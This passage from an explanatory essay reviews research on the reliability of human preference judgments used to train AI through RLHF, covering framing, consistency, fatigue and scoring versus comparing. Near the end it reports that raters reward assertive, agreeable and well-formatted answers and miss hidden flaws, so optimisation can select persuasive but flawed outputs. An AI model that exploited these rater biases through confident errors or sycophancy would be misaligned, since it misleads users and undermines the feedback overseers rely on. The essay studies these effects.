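| The participant, based on their chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| A random persona | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The participant's opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People clearly preferred the answers based on their own chats. But answers that had nothing to do with them still scored about 3.5, so a rating of 4.8 is less impressive than it looks. People also found the random persona harder to reject than the opposite one, particularly on the personal questions, so comparing a system only with the person's opposite is too easy a test.

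The false statements should be about as flattering as the true ones. Otherwise people may reject them for being unpleasant, as they seem to have done with the unfavorable investment predictions. For the traveler, "you would rather leave early than arrive late" and its reverse make a fair pair. "You waste money to avoid minor inconveniences" would be a poor false statement, because the traveler could reject it simply for being critical.

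The way the experiments fooled people suggests other safeguards. A system can ask for the person's own answer before showing its draft, keep the original choices in view, and ask about one statement at a time. It can also warn people that some statements are wrong. Johansson and colleagues found that people became more suspicious once they had caught one switch, so a warning would probably help. But suspicious people may also reject true statements, so the test has to count both the false statements people accept and the true ones they reject.

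People need to know afterwards which statements were false. Hall and colleagues told their participants about the reversals at the end, and thought the new opinions might otherwise have lasted.

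## Inconsistency and fatigue across repeated comparisons

A person's choices are a useful check on what others write about them only if the person would choose much the same way on another day. Researchers measure this with *test-retest agreement*, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often different people give the same answer. Researchers also look for circular preferences, where someone picks A over B, B over C and then C over A.

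### Reading the percentages

Suppose a traveler prefers the direct flight to the one with a layover and picks it 90% of the time. The rest of the time they misread the screen or are in an odd mood. If we ask twice, the answers match when both are the usual one or both are slips, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The 82% makes the preference look less stable than it is. If we ask three times and take the majority, we get the usual answer 97% of the time.

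An assistant that always predicted the traveler's usual answer would be right 90% of the time, which is more often than the traveler gives the same answer twice in a row. A machine's accuracy at predicting someone's answers can therefore exceed that person's test-retest agreement.

Asking the same question again, like pooling many people's answers, removes only random errors. If the traveler always picks the flight at the top of the list, they will give the same answer each time they see the same list, whichever flight is at the top.

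Disagreement between people is harder to interpret, because it combines slips with real differences in what people want. Suppose two labelers agree on 69% of comparisons. They might want the same things and each give their usual answer only 81% of the time. Or they might each give their usual answer 90% of the time but want different things on one pair in five (0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 18% = 69%). A majority vote works well if the disagreement comes from slips, but it overrules the minority if people want different things. Researchers have to ask the same people twice to find out which is the case.

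Peer reviewers seem to have real differences in how they weigh a paper's qualities. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied reviewers for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, who score each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and give an overall rating. They estimate that nearly 16% of the 2026 decisions would change if all reviewers combined these scores in the same way. The estimate relies on a simplified model of how the conference decides, and some of the variation between reviewers may be random.

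### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of invented patients in each. Six of the pairs came back in every session, in a different layout so that people would be less likely to recognize them. This one divided people, with 63% of choices going to patient A:

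| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

The larger of two studies analyzed answers from 52 people. They gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time on three divisive pairs, and at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. The 86% figure slightly overstates consistency, because whichever answer a person gave more often counts as the usual one. Someone who chose by coin flip 20 times would score about 59% on average.

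Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. They took longer over choices that went against their usual answer, for example 12.4 seconds rather than 9.1 on one pair. They also changed more often when the two patients were nearly equal according to the weights behind their choices. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving has no usual answer to stick to. This is a problem for researchers because the close pairs are the most informative about how a person trades years of life against time on the waiting list.

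Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's decision rules also changed between sessions. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then used it to choose between all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people.

But the comparison is uneven because the researchers fitted each person's model to all of that person's sessions and each session's model to only about 60 choices. Some of the disagreement between sessions is therefore estimation error. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, the session models still agreed on only 89% of pairs, so real instability accounts for roughly 9 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement.

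*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which 404 people each completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and least often on pairs with the fewest trade-offs. Their decision rules also drifted. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less closely the models of those sessions matched, which estimation error alone would not produce. This trend was weak, with a correlation of −0.12.

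Some people came to rely on fewer of the eight facts about each patient. They may have been taking shortcuts because they were tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An assistant should probably follow their earlier choices if they were tired and their later ones if they had learned something. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and also need to ask people about their reasons.

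The changes also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how steady their decision rules were. A model trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less steady half on both measures than for the 147 in the steadier half on both. For the less steady group, models trained on the first session also got worse over time.

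### People judging AI answers

In two early RLHF experiments, people usually agreed on which answer was better. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with the researchers on about 77%, at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on facts about the person. Ten people judged 75 of the pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. If everyone were equally consistent on every pair, this would mean that they chose the answer they usually preferred 80% of the time. The 68% figure somewhat understates their consistency, because calling the two answers about equal the second time counted as a change.

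People repeated 74% of the choices where they had called one answer much better, and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. There were so few choices that this difference could be due to chance. The researchers still tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, where it predicted 73% of the choices made by people who were not in its training data. A language model used as a judge and given the same personal facts predicted 60%.

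A system that knew everyone's usual answer could score up to about 85%, so the 73% is not the upper limit, even though people repeated only 74% of these choices themselves. Leaving out the slight preferences also loses information, because close comparisons can reveal the most about how people make trade-offs, as with the kidney patients.

### Preferences that go in circles

Changing one's mind about a close pair is different from holding preferences that can't fit together. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, so no set of scores can reproduce a circle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce circles with these gambles:

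| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10 in 24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

Participants saw the chances of winning only as a shaded part of a disc. Neighboring gambles look almost equally likely to win, so a person may go for the bigger prize and choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Between A and E, the difference in chances is too big to ignore, and the same person may choose E. One participant described this rule. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to circular choices, the participant said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

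Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose this way. Each then chose 20 times between each pair of gambles. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a circle, and the result was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. The students were almost certain that their preferences had been consistent.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that majority choices are misleading. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. Her majority choices form a circle, but her ranking on any given day is consistent because she chooses whichever place is closer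 to where she teaches that day.

They therefore test whether a mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. If it could, the following must hold for any three options:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

The adviser just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 equals the limit of 1. Another adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. His majority choices aren't circular, but no mixture of consistent rankings could produce these percentages.

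Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of choices pooled across people, many of them from experiments designed to produce circles. Four failed by a statistically significant margin, about as many as chance would produce. Only one of Tversky's eight students clearly failed. In a new experiment, 18 unscreened students each made 818 choices across three sets of gambles. One student failed on two sets, and nobody else failed on any.

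Most apparent circles could therefore come from preferences that are consistent at any moment but vary over time. This doesn't prove that people never have circular preferences, since Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture including circular preferences might fit the same data. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, notes that their approach assumes people draw a ranking at random for every choice, whereas the adviser keeps the same ranking all day.

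Other researchers still think some circles reflect real preferences. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people's majority choices formed predictable circles. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, Pogrebna and Butler (2018) concluded in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* that the circles in their experiments came from people's actual preferences and not from noise.

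Circles can also appear when researchers pool the choices of several people. If one labeler ranks three answers ABC, another BCA and another CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each labeler is consistent, but their pooled choices can't be represented by giving each answer a single score.

### Comparing and scoring

Researchers could ask people to score each answer instead of asking which of two is better. The usual argument for comparisons goes back to a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, each option has a true quality, and a person's impression of it is that quality plus a random error. When comparing two options, the person picks the one that seems better.

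Scores add another source of error, because people use scales differently. Suppose a strict teacher would give two essays 50 and 60, and a lenient one would give them 70 and 80. Both think the second essay is better. But if the strict teacher marks only the second essay and the lenient teacher marks only the first, the better essay gets 60 and the worse one gets 70. This would not have happened if either teacher had compared the two essays.

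Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested comparing and scoring on seven tasks. For each task, they recruited 100 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site and randomly assigned each person to one of the two methods. They turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items the person had scored higher.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
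|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

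(Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between people.)

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task. Differences in how strictly people score can't explain this, because the same person gave both scores in each pair. Comparing simply seems to be easier, just as a person may know which of two journeys is longer without knowing either distance. The advantage was smallest for taglines, where people were giving opinions, so the results for circles and cities may exaggerate how much comparisons help with preferences.

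A comparison also carries less information than a score. Shah and colleagues show that the error shrinks at the same rate with either method as judgments accumulate, so comparisons are more accurate only if they are sufficiently less noisy. But a little inconsistency is useful. If travelers always choose one flight over another, we learn which they prefer but not by how much. If their choices are split, we can also tell how large the gap is.

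*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that scores can beat rankings even when raters use the scale in arbitrary ways. That result is meant for settings such as peer review, where people take their time. In quick online tasks, people's scores may not match their own rankings, and ranking is often easier and faster. Labeling for AI includes both quick and careful work, from glancing at two-second clips to checking long answers.

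Schools and universities have tried marking by comparison, in which several assessors each decide which of two pieces of work is better. The main measure of success is reliability, the share of the variation in the estimated quality of the work that reflects real differences. Much of this reliability comes from collecting many comparisons. Across 49 such assessments, a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. Since each comparison covers two pieces, marking 100 essays would take 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends 41 comparisons per piece, based partly on simulations.

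### Whether people get tired

Making that many comparisons could tire people. *Decision fatigue* is the idea that making decisions is tiring and that later decisions suffer as a result. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, most of them about healthcare or finance. One analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts were less accurate when they had issued many forecasts that day. In a well-known study of parole hearings, judges were much more likely to release prisoners they saw in the morning or after a meal break.

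Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, think this evidence is weak. The order of cases is often not random, so an analyst who left the hardest companies until last would seem to be getting tired. Researchers have also rarely said in advance what effect fatigue should have, which makes it easy to find a pattern that fits afterwards.

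Andersson and colleagues tested whether fatigue changes the judgments of nurses who answer a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care. They predicted that tired nurses would fall back on the rating they gave most often and would also choose higher, safer ratings. Around midday, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside others who have just started, and calls reach them essentially at random. The researchers compared these two groups, as well as calls before and after breaks. They registered their plan before running the main tests. In every test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

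This evidence is stronger than that from the earlier studies, but it covers only two signs of fatigue. It doesn't show whether tired nurses were as accurate as rested ones. Andersson and colleagues also acknowledge that fatigue could have weaker effects or matter in other settings.

Surveys give a similar picture. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018) had people complete up to 30 choice tasks and found only a limited decline in the quality of their answers. Practice can also offset tiredness, because people get used to the task and may discover what they want. The two effects are hard to separate in the kidney experiments, where relying on fewer facts could be a sign of either practice or tiredness.

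Workers who label AI answers for hours at a time could be more vulnerable to fatigue than survey participants, or less so because they have more practice. None of these experiments followed such workers through a shift. A company could test this by showing labelers some pairs both early and late in a shift and checking whether test-retest agreement falls. It would also need pairs with a known correct answer, because a tired labeler who always picks the longer answer would still be consistent.

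## How framing, order and the form of the question change the answer

A person can give conflicting answers to two questions about the same options, even if they answer each question the same way every time. Psychologists first showed this clearly with gambles.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet was safe and the other offered a bigger prize. In this pair, the points counted toward real money:

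| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | 386 points |
| Risky bet | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 385 points |

Students first chose which bet they would rather play. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one student who had chosen the safe bet all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550.

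This combination could cost him money. Suppose the experimenter owns both bets and sells him the risky one for 550 points. He then swaps it for the safe bet, which he says he prefers, and sells that back for 400. He has lost 150 points and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

In a larger experiment with imaginary money, 173 students judged six such pairs:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the risky bet higher |
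|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the risky bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the risky one five times out of six, but those who chose the risky bet rarely put a higher price on the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that if students had a single preference and sometimes made mistakes, the two kinds of inconsistency should have been about equally common. The students weren't indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices.

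Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting it downward, usually by too little. An unlikely prize of 1,600 points needs a much larger adjustment than a near-certain 400, which needs hardly any. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, and the odds count for more. One student defended his price for a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning by saying that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter mentioned the odds, the student admitted that he hadn't been thinking about them.

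The kind of price people are asked for also matters. In another experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for. They chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher in 27% of pairs, and did the opposite in 13%. The bets also differed from those in the previous experiment, so the wording may not explain the whole change.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals persisted even after Grether and Plott changed the method.

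### Seen alone and seen together

The students saw the bets together when choosing and one at a time when pricing, so the reversal could have come from the task or from how the bets were shown. One student said his view of the risky bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* tested the two differences separately. People who saw bets one at a time favored the riskier ones, whether they were choosing or setting prices, while people who saw them together favored the safer ones. Part of the apparent difference between choosing and pricing may therefore come from whether people can compare the bets.

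Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the question the same and changed only what people saw. Students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY, and said what salary they would pay. Some saw both candidates and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries:

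| | Programs written in KY | Grade average (out of 5) | Salary when seen together | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| Candidate B | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |

Candidate B's $2,000 lead in the side-by-side group could be due to chance, but the change between the two conditions was far too large to be. Hsee argues that few people know whether 70 programs is a lot until they see that someone else has written 10. The students knew what a 4.9 grade average meant because it came from their own university. They rated how clear an idea they had of how good each figure was, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), and averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. Comparing options mostly helps people use information that they can't judge on its own.

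Sometimes comparing options clearly improves judgment. In Hsee (1998), one dinnerware set had 24 intact pieces, and a larger set had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set valued it more than people who saw only the larger set valued theirs, but people who saw both preferred the larger one.

In other cases it's unclear which judgment to trust. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each $500. Side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. The comparison makes the extra $100 obvious, but a person who accepts the first settlement will live next to someone who got more. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B,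 while also preferring B to A* (2018) gives a similar example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to prefer a political candidate who would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction over one who would create 1,000 jobs and has no conviction, but only when they see both.

Comparison can also exaggerate differences that won't matter later. A traveler looking at two seat maps might pay $40 for an extra inch of legroom and never notice it on the plane. *SAM Audio* (2025) provides some evidence that comparison widens the differences people perceive, from ratings of AI-generated sound. Raters who also had to say which of two outputs they preferred scored them about 0.15 points further apart, and an output got a lower score when it appeared next to a better one. Side-by-side ratings measured the difference between systems more precisely than ratings of one output at a time,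 which helps a company decide which system to release. But they don't show that a listener who hears only one output would care about the difference.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Changing the description of an option can have a similar effect. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 of them for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group was told that 400 people would die under the first program, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, though the programs were the same. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have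 answered differently with the other wording.

Most moral judgments are much less sensitive to wording than this. Demaree-Cotton reviewed such experiments in 2016 and estimated that changing the wording or order alters a moral verdict about 20% of the time. In 2021, McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments that described the same outcomes either positively or negatively. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' preference for studies that find an effect. If people were evenly divided on an issue and their opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.50 would move about 20 people in 100 from one verdict to the other, and a shift of 0.22 would move about 9.

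In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers moral cases in different orders, including the runaway-train stories about pushing a man and switching tracks. The philosophers' verdicts depended on which case they read first, about as much as other people's did. The order also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the one that distinguishes harming someone as a means from harming them as a side effect.

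This could happen if, for example, a philosopher who has just condemned the push also condemns the switch to be consistent, and then sees less reason to accept a principle that separates the two cases. A principle that seems to explain a person's judgments may therefore partly reflect the order in which they made them.

In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects of wording or order. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion on it.

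### The same effects in feedback for AI

RLHF relies on an assumption about what people mean when they prefer one clip or answer to another. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether they could make people's comparisons fit that assumption better. Participants compared clips of a vehicle that loses a point for every move and gains one point for every coin it collects and 50 for reaching its destination.

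Suppose that in one clip, the vehicle moves three steps away from the destination and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. In another, it moves three steps toward the destination and picks up nothing, for a total of −3. The first clip earns more points, but the second shows better driving because the vehicle ends six steps closer to the destination. Most RLHF software assumes that people prefer the clip that earned more points. Another possibility is that they prefer the one with less *regret*, meaning that its moves were closer to the best possible ones.

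Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone how the points worked, so that people's goal would stay the same, and then tried three ways of changing their answers:

- **Showing a number.** About 40 people in each group saw either the points each clip had earned or its regret, without any instruction to use the number. Both numbers moved people's preferences toward the matching rule.
- **Training.** Ten people in each group learned to apply one of the rules, and followed it more closely afterwards. When other participants had to apply their training to a new game, only those who had learned to count points were reliably affected. Those who had learned the regret rule reported more trouble concentrating.
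- **Rewording the question.** Nine people in each group answered one of three questions. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved preferences slightly toward the points rule, compared with "Which path do you prefer?" The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no reliable difference.

In a version of the game with random teleports, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" reliably moved people toward the regret rule, although the researchers had designed the question to favor a different rule. The groups were small and the wording had modest effects, so the results for particular phrases may not replicate.

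Agents usually learned better from preferences that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had influenced in this way. People can change their answers without being inconsistent, because a question about outcomes differs from a question about decisions. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, winning the lottery is better than losing it, even if buying the ticket was a bad decision. Problems arise when a labeler answers one of these questions and the software treats the answer as a response to the other.

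The choice between scoring and comparing also affects feedback on chatbots. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual AI answers and separate comparisons of the same answers. They report that the two methods disagreed about 60% of the time. In most of the disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other didn't (45% of 500 human comparisons). The two methods favored opposite answers in only 14% of the comparisons, and some of those differences probably came from different people doing the scoring and the comparing.

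Still, the form of the question changed whether one system looked clearly better than another. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. When people compared the chatbot's answers with a reference model's, the chatbot won 45.1% of the time with the comparison-trained model, 39.2% with the score-trained one and 33.9% with neither. When people scored answers one at a time, the two reward models improved the chatbot by 4.3 and 5.0 points, so neither was clearly better.

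The question's format also affects AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), they favored assertive and wordy answers more when comparing two answers than when scoring each alone, even when told to judge only whether the answer followed the user's request.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar problems in existing data. In one dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request about maximizing its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second could pass for an engineering question on a quick read,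 so the person may have misread it rather than changed their values.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and they concluded that the person had no real preference about it. They may be right, but PRISM participants saw several answers to their opening message at once, and a plain greeting could look poor next to a friendlier one, as with the sound ratings.

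Removing the least consistent raters from the harm dataset changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistent ratings err toward permissiveness. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering by consistency could therefore favor strict raters without making the data more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

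The instructions labelers receive also influence their answers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) point out in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that companies tell labelers in advance how to interpret good behavior. They argue that RLHF is partly survey research and falls short of established survey standards, including checks on whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure.

### A preference to find or one to make

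These results could mean that people have stable preferences and every question measures them with some error. They could also mean that people often build a preference when asked, out of whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call the result a *constructed preference*. If preferences are constructed, "I'll know it when I see it" is misleading, because there may be no fixed preference to recognize until the person sees the options and starts comparing them.

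If people have a stable preference and only make random mistakes, different forms of the question should give the same answer once researchers have asked often enough. But if the question helps create the preference, each form should keep producing its own answer however often they ask. The results with gambles are strong evidence against the random-mistake explanation, because most of the reversals went in the same direction and the student who priced the risky bet higher did so three times in a row.

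People whose answers conflict may still have a stable preference that some questions measure badly. For example, asking people to price a gamble may exaggerate the appeal of a big prize, while asking them to choose between gambles shows what they really want. If so, people who learn of the conflict should be able to say which answer was wrong, and their answers should agree more under better conditions.

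There is some evidence for both. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after the experimenter explained how they could lose points in a series of trades. The other two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. Some of the nine who changed may have just given in, because the experimenter pressed them harder and harder. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of incentives, repetition, feedback and markets, and Collins and James (2015) credit these factors with making reversals less common.

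The philosophers' judgments are better evidence for construction. They had seen both cases before they judged the principle, and many had thought about such cases for years. If they had been consulting a settled view, the order of the cases should have made little difference. The earlier evidence that a falsely recorded choice can change later preferences also fits construction, because it suggests people work out what they want partly from what they seem to have chosen.

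But construction can't explain all the evidence. Most moral verdicts stay the same when the wording changes, and people choosing between kidney patients almost never changed their minds about the easy pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one AI answer is clearly better. Construction seems to matter most when the options are close or unfamiliar, or when two good considerations conflict, as with the neighbor's settlement.

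Even a constructed preference can be useful. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues regard that as a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. Training on it is much less reasonable if the other 25% are the cases in which B appeared first. The developer has to know what changed between the contexts and decide whether it should matter.

A more direct test would be to ask people both ways, show them any conflict and let them decide which answer to keep, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with rules and choices. Half of the travelers could choose between two flights and then price each one separately, while the other half could price them first. If both groups settle on the same flight, they probably had a preference that at least one of the questions measured badly. If each group keeps its first answer, the order of the questions has helped shape what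 they want.

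## Persuasive but flawed options

A traveler whose choices never depend on wording or order can still book a bad flight if the options were selected because they look good. Suppose an AI agent drafts itineraries, and 5% of them have a connection too short to make. The short connection makes the trip look faster, so the traveler prefers these itineraries to any workable one. If the agent books a draft at random, the traveler gets an impossible connection 5% of the time. If it writes 20 drafts and the traveler picks a favorite, the favorite is flawed whenever at least one of the 20 is, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 64 drafts, it's 96%.

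An ordinary test of the traveler's judgment would hardly reveal the problem. If shown random pairs of drafts, the traveler would choose a flawed itinerary over a workable one in only 9.5% of the pairs (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). RLHF is more like picking a favorite from many drafts than judging random pairs, because training pushes a system toward whatever scores highest.

The example is extreme, since every flawed itinerary looks better than every good one. If the flawed ones usually looked worse, people choosing a favorite from 20 would rarely pick one. So the danger depends on whether the errors people miss also make an option more attractive.

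### What raters reward

People seem to miss more factual errors when an answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had AI models write answers in either a cautious or an assertive style, and paid crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Judged against these checks, the workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal style, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers.

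Other workers scored the answers' overall quality, and the more assertive answers got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could be partly because good answers sound assertive. But the scores were not very sensitive to accuracy. In a related experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

Asking people about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve this. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. The workers rightly called these answers irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question. Their general impression of an answer apparently influenced how they judged its details.

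People also tend to favor answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two AI answers. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer the workers picked. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favored truthful answers.

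But agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared HH-RLHF with data from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public website where people vote between two chatbots' answers to their own messages, and with Community Alignment, for which people in five countries chose among four answers. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

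| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference, all claims | Difference, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so it is too broad to say that people simply like being agreed with. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favored answers that agreed with moral claims the AI grader considered wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's participants may have been thinking more about values. The grader is an imperfect judge of moral claims, though it matched the majority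 of human graders on 92% of a test set.

These researchers all decided in advance which cues to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used software to find the ways in which paired answers most often differed, and then estimated how each difference affected the vote, holding length constant. They covered seven datasets and left out questions with objectively correct answers. Here are some of the results:

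| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

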